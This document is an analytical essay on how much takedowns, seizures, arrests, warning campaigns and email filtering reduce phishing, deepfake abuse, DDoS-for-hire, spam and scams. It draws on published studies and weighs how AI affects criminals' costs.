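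Reported removal times for the phishing pages themselves are fairly short. Axur, a company that sells removals, removed 44,000 phishing pages in 2025 and put the median uptime for that year at 9.76 hours. Its competitor Netcraft advertises a median removal time of 33 minutes in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers. The figures also depend on when measurement starts, since a time measured from the company's removal request doesn't account for people victimized before then.

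Researchers without a product to sell also found that phishing domains are short-lived. For *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domain names that attackers register for phishing, researchers reported 768 domains to their registrars and left others unreported. The reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average and the unreported ones 61 minutes. Reporting made no visible difference, probably because the registrars had already heard about the domains from someone else. The study also found that faster removal barely affects how many malicious domains a registrar attracts.

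Studies that follow the domain name until its registration ends find much longer times. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, examined 690,502 phishing domains from 2021 to 2024 and found that deregistration came 11.5 days after detection on average. They say the domains stayed accessible throughout, but a host can delete a page long before the registrar cancels its name. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for domains in scam texts that phone users had forwarded to the spam-reporting number 7726. It cites another study that found a median of about half an hour for such domains. Scammers also re-register and reuse old names, which makes a domain's life look longer than that of any one scam.

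Most reports eventually lead to action. Luke Wood of Netcraft wrote in an email quoted by Lisse (2026) that the company had reported 261,995 confirmed phishing domains during 2025 and that only 0.34%, or about 890, were still outstanding. But DNSRF, a research group that tracks domain abuse, found that registries and registrars had acted on fewer than 80% of reports within 24 hours. In the attacks that Oest and colleagues studied, the last victim had typically visited the phishing site by then.

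Removal is probably much faster now than in 2007, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Karen Rose, a co-author of Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025*, describes phishing criminals' operations as "profitable and growing".

Fast removal may also just move phishing pages to hosts in other countries. In *A Decade of Proactive Protection*, Netcraft, which removes such pages for the British government, credits this work with cutting the UK's share of the world's phishing addresses from 5% in 2016 to 1–2% now. This helps British hosting companies, but British customers can still reach phishing pages hosted abroad.

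### Posts that other people copy

A phishing page sits still and waits for visitors, while a post on a social network sets off further posts. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled what removal achieves in that case. Let *n*\* be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly sets off. If *n*\* is below one, a single post leads to 1 + *n*\* + *n*\*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*\*) posts in total, counting itself. Removing every such post after a delay Δ cuts the direct number to a smaller value, *n*\*(Δ), and the share of harmful posts avoided is

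harm reduction = (*n*\* − *n*\*(Δ)) / (1 − *n*\*(Δ))

The other important quantity is the half-life, the time a post takes to set off half of its direct successors. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 20 hours for Instagram and almost nine days for YouTube. In their model, removing a post after a day still has some use even when the half-life is only minutes, because interest in the post fades slowly after the initial rush.

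They fitted the model to about 760,000 tweets from late 2022 under hashtags often linked to harmful content. For #climatescam, *n*\* was typically 0.75, so one post led to four in total. Removal after 24 hours cut that to about 2.8, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, *n*\* was 0.44, and the reduction was 13%. Removal reduced posts more on the topic that spread more easily, because each post it prevented would have led to more posts. By the same formulas, removal within an hour would reduce posts by about 47% and 23%.

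These percentages assume that somebody finds every harmful successor and that the platform removes each one on the same schedule. Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the current limit under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the law only requires platforms to act "expeditiously".

Real delays are much longer than a day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the platforms' own reports to an EU database for 2024 to estimate the average time between posting and removal: six days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. TikTok took an average of six days to remove intimate images posted without consent and 54 to remove fraud. The data cover only content that platforms labelled illegal, which is less than 1% of what they moderate, because they usually cite their own rules instead.

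In the team's simulation of a social network, removing illegal content after an average delay of under nine hours cut the amount in circulation by at least 95%. With a delay of one day, about 60% fewer people saw any, and beyond 46 days removal had almost no effect on the amount in circulation. The 60% reduction is much larger than the 13% to 29% that Schneider and Rizoiu found for the same delay. The two models measure somewhat different things, but part of the gap probably comes from how they treat copies. The simulation deletes a removed message from every feed at once, while in Schneider and Rizoiu's model each new post stays up for its own 24 hours.

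Most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the content. Platforms say they typically act within a day of a report, so a legal deadline that starts with the report would not shorten most of the delay. Platforms that fear fines for missing a deadline may also delete legal posts rather than check them properly. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour rule over its effect on free expression.

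Reporting doesn't always work, either. In November 2026, the *Irish Examiner* covered the problem in *Social media sites leaving up scam content despite reports* (McCurry, 2026), a story involving a centre that hears disputes between platforms and users in Ireland and the rest of the EU. People go to the centre when something has gone wrong, so its cases can't show how often platforms ignore reports. But they suggest that platforms' figures on response times leave out an important group, the users whose reports led to nothing.

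### AI-made sexual images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces these removal requirements and can seek fines.

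Two days is a long time to leave up a post that is spreading. If sexual images spread like the two Twitter topics, which is only an assumption, Schneider and Rizoiu's formulas imply that 83% to 89% of the posts directly prompted by an image would appear within 48 hours. The 48 hours also start only once the victim has found the image and asked for its removal. The duty is still worth having, because an image that stays up can reach an employer or a relative years later.

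A site that exists to publish such images is unlikely to honour removal requests, so prosecutors have gone after the domain names. In June 2026 US authorities used the act to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, said in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* that the sites carried hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos. TechSpot reports that French investigators counted about 14,000 people depicted, 200,000 user accounts and four million views a month. The operation required help from Italian police, who alerted the Americans, and French police, who arrested an alleged administrator in Nice.

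Three months later, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026), in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, announced what it called the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. Under a court order, it took the domains of 12 sites that sold fake sexual videos of about 1,200 real people, mostly women in public life. The case began with a complaint from one of the people depicted, according to Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites, says many more are out there*. The office had charged nobody when it announced the seizure. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reported that District Attorney Alvin Bragg also said he knew of domestic violence cases in which partners threatened to release deepfakes. Seizing celebrity sites does little for those victims, since an abuser can send the image directly to people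 who know them.

An operator whose domain name is seized but who still has the videos can reopen the same site under another name. Bragg's office expects this and plans to watch for it. A deepfake site that depends on regular visitors and paying customers has to let them know where it went, whereas a phisher can just put the new link in the next email. The operator can use AI to rebuild the site in an afternoon, but will find it harder to regain four million monthly views. If this reasoning is right, seizures should hurt large, well-known sites much more than small ones.

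Evidence on whether deepfake sites come back is thin. San Francisco has pursued a related business for longer, the "nudifier" sites that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The city sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* that by June 2025 the city had shut down ten sites and won a permanent injunction and $100,000 from one company. By February 2026 it had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers in total, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, called the problem "as urgent as ever". The increase could mean that closed sites returned, that new operators entered a profitable business, or that the city found more sites.

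### Copies and new versions

Once a platform has removed an image, it can block new uploads of it without waiting for another report. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, for each new upload and checks it against a list of hashes of banned images. Changing a single pixel changes an ordinary hash completely, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what the picture looks like and usually still match after resizing or compression. Hashes also let platforms cooperate without sharing the images themselves. With the StopNCII service, for example, a victim computes the hash on their own device and sends only the hash to participating companies.

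Hash matching relies on abusers having a limited number of pictures. They can crop or edit a photo to evade the list, but only so far before it stops being the same photo. A generator can now make new pictures of the same person, with different poses and backgrounds, as often as the abuser likes. These aren't copies of known files, so neither kind of hash should match them. The Take It Down Act's duty to look for copies doesn't cover them either, because it extends only to identical copies.

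If an abuser uploads one image 200 times, the victim can report it once and hash matching can catch the other 199 copies. If the abuser uploads 200 different generated images instead, the victim has to find and report each one. At five minutes per report, that takes nearly 17 hours, and the 48-hour clock starts separately for each image. CFake's collection had about 22 images and videos per person depicted, so if they were all different, matching one would have left about 21 others online.

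Hash matching still helps when many people share the same file, which is how a single image reaches a large audience. It does much less against one determined abuser who can keep generating new images. Stopping that person requires detecting images nobody has seen before, or closing the account that keeps uploading them.

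## Shutting down criminal services and arresting the people behind them

Removing a page or an image interrupts one attacker, but many attackers rent their tools from the same suppliers. Spammers rent botnets, and password thieves rent infostealers, malicious programs that copy the logins saved on an infected computer. People who want to knock a website or a rival gamer offline pay about $20 a month to subscribe to a booter, a site that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. If police shut down one of these services, all its customers lose their tool on the same day.

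How much a shutdown achieves depends on how quickly the service's customers find another supplier. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers. If each needs three days to find a replacement, they lose a combined 3,000 days of attacking, but if each needs only an hour, they lose about 42. AI probably shortens the search, because a newcomer who can get it to write a site's code in an afternoon can launch a replacement sooner.

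### Booters after two rounds of seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough account of such a shutdown. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 large booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) arrested an 18-year-old operator. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. The NCA also ran fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that buying attacks is illegal.

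The researchers had unusually good data. They hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized domains were sent to, and logged 20.7 million requests there. They also gathered traffic estimates for 94 booter domains, four sets of attack records, and more than 36,000 forum posts and chat messages. Some of the team had helped police pick the targets, which could have biased them toward reporting success, but most of their findings are disappointing for the police.

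Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. The median time operators took to put a site online after registering a new domain fell from eight hours to two. A booter that loses its domain every 142 days, the gap between the two rounds, and returns after 19 hours is online 99.4% of the time.

But the returning sites had far fewer visitors. Before December the seized domains drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later their replacements drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, slightly more than those round figures imply. The comparison is also between the 25 booters that returned and the old traffic of all 48. If the 25 had accounted for half of that traffic, they lost 50–60% of their own visitors, still a large loss for a site that was offline for less than a day.

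Like visitors to a seized deepfake site, a booter's customers have to find the service again themselves. The address they knew now led to a police warning. Operators announced new addresses on Telegram, but this only helped customers who followed the right channel. A major directory of booters had closed after the seizures, and booters were disappearing from search results. About 75% of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried only one of them, so most customers probably didn't have a second booter in mind. Many operators had erased their records and asked customers to register again, when any booter could have been a fake run by the NCA. Paying was also awkward because PayPal had closed booters' accounts years earlier.

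Losing customers costs an operator much more than the outage itself. A booter that is offline for nineteen hours loses less than a day's income, while one that loses 60% of its customers for six weeks loses about 25 days' income, even if they all return afterwards.

### What happened to the attacks

Many booters send small requests with a forged return address to badly configured computers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy computers that researchers run to record these "reflected" attacks. Netscout, a network security company, records both reflected and direct attacks on its customers. Booters also publish running totals of their attacks on their sites. The table shows how each weekly count changed after the December seizures. The last column is calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regressions, which account for trend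 and season.

| Source of the count | Before | After | Raw fall | Adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks (mostly reflected) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks (direct) | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

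Vu and colleagues summarise the fall in attacks as 20–40% and call this an upper bound, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. In their own estimates for Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, the adjusted fall was 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% for Netscout's UDP attacks, almost the same as a year later. However, AmpPot showed no fall in 2021, and all the sources agreed on a fall only in 2022. The seizures probably did reduce attacks, but perhaps by much less than 20–40%.

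The reduction ended within about six weeks, and the May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the data. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both rounds, and small newcomers made up the rest of the recovery. The police therefore did lasting damage to many booter businesses, but the number of attacks returned to its earlier level. The operators who gave up in December were probably the least committed, which would explain why everyone hit in May returned.

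Researchers disagree about whether an earlier round of takedowns, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, reduced attacks. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, found that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes another team's study, which found no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study covered too short a period to account for seasonal variation. Whichever study is right, the second team noted that seizing a booter's website leaves the misconfigured computers that produce the traffic online, where the next booter can use them.

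The longest worldwide effect that Collier and colleagues measured came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter adverts in October 2016. Attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks. Police had arrested the operators of vDOS, a leading booter, seven weeks before the ban, which may explain part of the drop. An effect from the ban is consistent with evidence from 2022, when booters could replace their websites much more easily than they could reach their customers.

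### Spam botnets

Shutdowns of spam suppliers have sometimes lasted longer. McColo, a Californian hosting company, lost its internet connection on 11 November 2008, which took the servers controlling several major botnets offline. Spam fell, and Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop using email arriving at a British internet provider. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, probably in part because some companies counted only the spam that got past their first filters.

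The hijacked computers remained infected, so they started sending spam again when McColo got its connection back for a few hours. The botnets' owners only needed new control servers. Google researchers quoted in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009) said spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery.

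The Rustock botnet is a more encouraging case. A team led by Microsoft shut it down in March 2011, when it was sending up to 13.8 billion emails a day. Global spam fell by 33.6% over two days, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011). Other botnets quickly sent more, and Silicon UK reported that spam for March as a whole was down only about 2%, though the shutdown came halfway through the month. But CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) reports that the security company Commtouch counted 94 billion spam emails a day in early 2012, compared with about 150 billion just before the shutdown.

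That is a fall of 37%, and no booter seizure has had an effect that lasted nearly as long. Many other things can change in a year, so Rustock's end may not explain the whole fall. But a botnet is also harder to replace than a website, since the next owner first has to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. That work made the redeployment cost *F* high, and cheap text and code remove only part of it.

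### Lumma and the infostealer market

In May 2025 police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma, one of the most widely rented infostealers. The security company Trend Micro describes what followed in *Back to Business*. Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the main server was in a country the police couldn't reach. The developer said the authorities had instead broken in remotely and wiped the disks twice, including the backups, but that the team had since restored access. Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted, and the number returned to normal by July. Lumma also moved away from Cloudflare, an American company that had hidden the location of its servers, and made more use of Russian providers.

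Other criminals seem to have hurt Lumma more than the police did. Between late August and October 2025, somebody, allegedly a competitor, published passport numbers, bank details and other personal data of five people supposedly behind the service. Nobody has confirmed that they ran it. Lumma's Telegram accounts were also reportedly hijacked in September. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* records a sharp fall in Lumma's activity over this period, with customers moving to two rivals, Vidar and StealC. Trend Micro later found that Lumma was recovering again by the week of 20 October.

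The market as a whole has kept growing. The security company Flashpoint counted 7.4 million devices infected with infostealers in the first half of 2026, 27% more than in the previous six months (Muncaster, 2026, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*). The three most common infostealers were Vidar, StealC and Lumma. European police and Microsoft took down hundreds of servers linked to StealC and other malware in June 2026, but StealC's operators rebuilt their network, and police had to dismantle more than 100 servers in November.

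Some operations take longer to recover. DanaBot, a malicious program that police also hit in May 2025, took six months to return (ThaiCERT, *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation*, 2025). A shutdown can also help victims even if the service comes back. In the November 2026 operation, investigators found 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims (Martin, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, 2026). Those people can now check whether they were affected and change their passwords, which makes the stolen ones useless even if StealC rebuilds its servers.

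### Warning the customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid Google to warn people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The ads had a surprisingly large effect, and Vu and colleagues say the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on UK and US targets, scaling both series to start at 100. Both grew during 2017, with a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the six months the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 while the UK slope fell to −0.1, which means attacks on UK targets were flat. They stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, then jumped and started growing again.

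This evidence comes from one campaign in one country, and the comparison assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country, which is plausible for gamers attacking each other. A British court also sentenced a man for offences connected with vDOS just before the adverts began, but the drop in UK attacks after the sentencing lasted only three weeks. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects, so the British result may have been partly luck.

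If the adverts worked, they probably worked on beginners, who might not have known that booters were illegal. New beginners arrive every year, so the police would have to keep paying for adverts, which they could afford at this price. The adverts would do little to deter an experienced fraudster, and anybody who asks a chatbot instead of a search engine wouldn't see them.

### When the threat of arrest deters

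The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. Over a year, crime pays if

*B* > *a* × *L*

where *B* is the year's profit, *a* is the chance of being caught and convicted in that year, and *L* is what the punishment costs the offender, in money terms. If *B* is $50,000 and *L* is $500,000, the chance of conviction has to exceed 10% to make the crime unprofitable. If AI lets the same person earn $200,000, it has to exceed 40%.

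A filter can check every message, but a court sentences a person once, however many messages that person sent. Cheap attempts therefore raise *B* but not necessarily *a*, though a bigger operation may raise *a* somewhat because it leaves more evidence and gives police a better reason to investigate. For an offender in a country that won't extradite, *a* is close to zero, so even a very long sentence makes hardly any difference.

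Punishments for running booters have often been light. One British operator of four booters received a suspended sentence and was ordered to do 100 hours of unpaid work and pay £800 in costs. Another went to prison for 21 months and had to repay almost £70,000. The operators of vDOS, also a booter, reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years.

Collier and colleagues found that publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Attacks were 24% lower for three weeks after the vDOS sentencing in Britain, and 40% lower for eight weeks around the sentencing of a man behind the Mirai botnet in October 2018. They found no significant change after several other sentences.

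Police action can also provoke attackers. In April 2018 police seized the domain of Webstresser, a large booter, and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks worldwide fell by 21% for three weeks, though they did not fall significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, however, rose by 146%. Collier and colleagues think the increase was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

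Arrests may have had a slower effect on attitudes. Vu and colleagues found that the old belief that booters were legal, or that police ignored them, had become much less common on HackForums, and some operators said they wanted to leave the business. Becker's formula predicts that arrests would have a much weaker effect on the head of a scam compound, who would lose far more income by quitting than a teenager with a small booter and may have protection where the compound operates.

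### The 2026 crackdown on scams

In November 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced what it called its largest crackdown on scammers. Since 6 March, prosecutors had taken action against more than 800 defendants in over 400 cases. These actions include new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences, so the defendant total isn't a count of new arrests, and some of the cases probably began before March.

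The announcement's figure of nearly $17 billion in seized funds comes from FBI Director Kash Patel and covers Operation Blackout, the FBI's campaign against scam centres, not the 400 cases. Markovic (2026), in *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings*, adds that the operation dismantled more than 29 compounds and helped over 2,200 trafficked workers return home.

The $17 billion seized can't be compared directly with the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025, because seized money can come from many years of crime and from victims in many countries. Taking the money does raise *L* and may leave the organisers with less to spend on new compounds, but it reduces fraud only if they can't replace the money.

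Patel also said the FBI had warned more than 11,000 Americans about scams aimed at them and prevented over $690 million in losses. If the warnings account for all of that, each saved about $63,000 on average. That is plausible, since the average investment fraud complaint in 2025 involved about $118,500, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much people would have paid without the warning. Even if the $690 million figure is accurate, it equals only about 3% of the losses reported for 2025.

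An operation in West Africa produced similar kinds of results. Starks (2026), in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*, reported 28 arrests, 117 rescued trafficking victims and hundreds of seized devices in October. Meta removed 3.7 million accounts, groups and pages based in the region from Facebook and Instagram. Investigators identified more than $11 million that they might be able to freeze, but it wasn't clear how much they would.

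These operations did a great deal for the people they rescued, but the numbers mainly measure the authorities' effort rather than changes in fraud. Removing 3.7 million accounts might seriously disrupt scammers or delay them by a week, depending on how fast they can register new ones. Finding out whether fraud fell would require measuring it before and after the operations, as researchers did for booters with decoy computers, but no equivalent measurement exists for scams. The FBI's complaint totals for 2026 will offer a rough check once they are published, though complaints could fall for other reasons or rise just because a larger share of victims reported.

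### Whether AI leaves fewer people to arrest

A compound with hundreds of workers is hard to hide. If AI took over finding targets and building trust in the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues described, about 39 people would remain. Police would have fewer people to arrest and a smaller building to find, and they would no longer learn how a compound operates from workers who escaped. The smaller group could also move to another country much more easily, so *F* would fall for the whole operation.

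On the other hand, those 39 would include the organisers and the skilled staff who persuade victims to hand over their money. Arresting a trafficked texter achieves nothing, because the compound can bring in another and the texter is a victim too. Arresting someone from the smaller group would do more damage, if police can identify them and the country they live in cooperates.

Compounds evidently still relied on large numbers of people in 2026. Operation Blackout helped 2,200 workers return home, about 76 for each compound it dismantled. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. But raids are more likely to find crowded compounds than a small team running chatbots from an apartment, so a shift towards AI could be under way without showing up in these figures.

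There is less evidence on whether a smaller group would be easier to isolate. The Lumma case suggests it might be, since exposing five alleged insiders coincided with a much bigger drop than the loss of 2,300 domains did. But the effect wore off within weeks, and nobody had arrested the five.

Booters have a similar weak point, which is their reliance on people to keep their servers running. Collier and colleagues recommended in a talk that police target these workers, because the job takes some technical skill but is tedious and low-status. AI could remove this weakness because it is well suited to tedious server maintenance. Flashpoint says criminals already have systems that sort and test stolen logins without constant human supervision, but this is a security vendor's description and doesn't show how many people the systems have replaced.

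It's also hard to tell whether raids just push compounds into other countries. Gressel and colleagues studied compounds in Southeast Asia, while the October 2026 operation began with raids in Ghana. Asian groups may have moved to Africa under pressure, or African groups may have copied a profitable business, and counting raids can't show which happened. To show relocation, investigators would need to trace organisers or money from a closed compound to a new one.

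## Detection and filtering

A mail filter can block a message before anybody loses money, even when the sender's identity and country are unknown. Email spam is the best test of how much filtering achieves, because sending it was almost free long before generative AI.

### Twelve million emails per sale

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how much spam it takes to make a sale. The Storm botnet's operators sent orders to hijacked computers through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the spam passing through them so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Recipients got no more spam than they would have otherwise.

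In 26 days the computers under observation tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, 10,522 led to a visit, and 28 led to an attempted purchase, or about one for every 12 million emails the computers tried to send. The copied shop showed an error at checkout, so the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the 28 attempts would have ended in payment.

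The 28 orders were worth $2,732, or less than $8 per million emails sent. Spammers for hire reportedly charged about $80 per million, so a customer would have paid nearly $28,000 to make those sales, and the pharmacy would probably have kept half the revenue. Kanich and his co-authors concluded that Storm's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves and paying for little more than a few programmers. The team saw roughly 1.5% of the botnet, which suggests total sales of about $3.5 million a year. With only 28 orders, chance alone could move that estimate by a third in either direction.

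The researchers also added their own test accounts to the delivery lists. Of every million pharmacy emails sent to those accounts, 68 reached a Gmail inbox, 17 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached Hotmail. A commercial filtering device at the researchers' university let through about 1,300 per million. The whole campaign drew 30 visits per million emails. If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail, almost half the people who saw the email would have had to click on it, which is hard to believe. Most visitors probably had weaker filters or were looking through their junk folders.

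In the break-even formula, these filters lowered *p* but not *c*, since an email cost Storm the same whether Hotmail rejected it or somebody read it. Small improvements in a good filter therefore matter a lot. Blocking 99.95% of emails instead of 99.9% halves the number that arrive and so halves the spammer's sales. Kanich and colleagues say that filters pushed spammers into sending more email, but the researchers still thought the profit margin was thin enough for new defences to hurt.

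Filtering can also raise *c* indirectly. Two other Storm campaigns sent fake greeting cards to install the botnet's software, and about one in twelve visitors ran it. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day, so each card a filter stopped made it harder for Storm to replace the machines it lost.

### Why large mail providers filter well

A filter that serves a billion mailboxes learns from all of them. If the first hundred recipients mark a message as spam, the provider can block it for everyone else and remove copies it has already delivered. The provider usually has time to do this. Only about 10% of the people who visited the fake pharmacy did so immediately after Storm sent the email, and another 10% took between a week and a month.

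Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of unwanted emails, or nearly 15 billion a day. If that rate is accurate, up to 15 million a day get through, which is about one every five or six months for each of Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users. The rate is Google's own figure, and actual numbers vary widely around the average, but such a low average helps explain why most people no longer think of spam as a serious problem.

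Email filtering has become more concentrated. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) looked up where the million most popular internet domains receive their mail. In July 2026, Google handled mail for 21.8% of the domains that accept it, and Microsoft for 16.8%. The share running their own mail server had halved since 2016, from 44.6% to 22.4%. These percentages count domains, not messages, so gmail.com, with its billions of users, counts the same as a small business's domain. The two companies' share of mailboxes could be quite different.

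Concentration makes filtering mistakes worse for honest senders. If either company wrongly marks a small firm's mail as spam, the firm loses contact with a large share of its customers at once. Berezin suggests that anyone who has tried to set up a new mail server in 2026 is familiar with this problem.

### Making senders identify themselves

Email lets a sender type in any return address, so for decades a spammer could claim to be a bank. Three technical standards deal with this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what the receiving server should do with a message that fails the checks.

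Google and Yahoo put much more pressure on senders to adopt these standards in February 2024. Anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses must now authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints below a limit. Gmail had required some form of authentication from all senders since 2022, which Kumaran says cut the unauthenticated messages its users received by 75%.

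Google's new rules for email senders reduced unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion over 2024, according to Google figures relayed in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail blocks about twenty times as many unwanted emails, 15 billion a day or more than five trillion a year. Some of the 265 billion were also ordinary newsletters from companies that hadn't set up their mail properly. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail may now reject non-compliant messages.

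Other mail providers benefit less than they could. Berezin found that the owners of only 46.9% of the 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC policy ask receivers to quarantine or reject every message that fails. Most of the others ask receivers to do nothing. He thinks the 2024 rules are partly responsible, because they required senders to have a policy but not a strict one, and many domain owners did no more than that.

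Authentication also proves only which domain sent a message, so a phisher can register a domain that looks like a bank's and authenticate it. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* found that 89% of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. A later Help Net Security article, *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*, reports that 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC. But a message can fail DMARC and still pass another check, so the two figures don't show that fraudsters have got worse at authentication.

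Authentication probably helps mainly by letting filters reliably link a sender's track record to a domain. If nobody else can send as a given domain, every complaint about its mail counts against its owner. A blocked spammer then has to start again with a new domain, which raises the redeployment cost *F*.

### What a filter can observe

Filters rely on four kinds of evidence, and AI-written text affects them very unevenly.

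A filter can check a message's content, meaning its wording, links and attachments. Spammers were already varying their wording in 2008, when the Storm botnet used templates and word lists to assemble a slightly different message for each recipient. AI does this far better, and can write a hundred versions of a message that share hardly any phrases. It also removes the spelling mistakes that used to give spam away. But the link in the message still has to lead somewhere, and a filter can check the destination.

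Reputation is the record of the computer, domain or account that sent the message. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single widely used blacklist. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. A blacklist can block mail from these computers however well it is written, but many of the mail systems that Storm targeted didn't seem to use one.

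Filters can also check how an account behaves, such as how many messages it sends, how many go to addresses that don't exist and how many recipients complain. An attacker can make each account look more normal by sending less from it, but then needs more accounts to send the same number of emails. Sending a million emails a day takes 200 accounts at 5,000 emails each, or 20,000 accounts at 50 each. AI could help the attacker run 20,000 accounts, but the attacker would still have to obtain them.

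Finally, platforms can look for links between accounts. A thousand accounts that registered from the same few internet addresses, or whose names follow the same pattern, probably belong to one person, even if each looks harmless alone. AI weakens the naming clue because it can invent a thousand different profiles, but it doesn't provide the separate internet connections needed to hide the shared addresses.

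### How much spam AI writes, and whether it gets through

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise AI-written text and measured how often it was wrong on emails that predate ChatGPT and so were almost certainly written by people. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). It was writing only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks for payment.

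In these emails, spammers used AI to tidy up their English and to produce several versions of one message. The AI-written emails put no more pressure on the reader than human-written spam did. Barracuda says the better writing is likely to help emails get past filters, but the study can't confirm this because it covers only emails that Barracuda had caught. If AI-written spam evaded the filter much more often than human-written spam, the true share of spam written by AI would be above 51%.

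The economics of spam are consistent with this light use. In one laboratory test, rewording a spam email with an LLM cost 0.17 cents, more than 200 times what the average Storm pharmacy email earned. Like personalisation, rewording costs too much to do for each recipient of the cheapest spam, but sending each version to 10,000 recipients cuts the cost to 17 cents per million emails.

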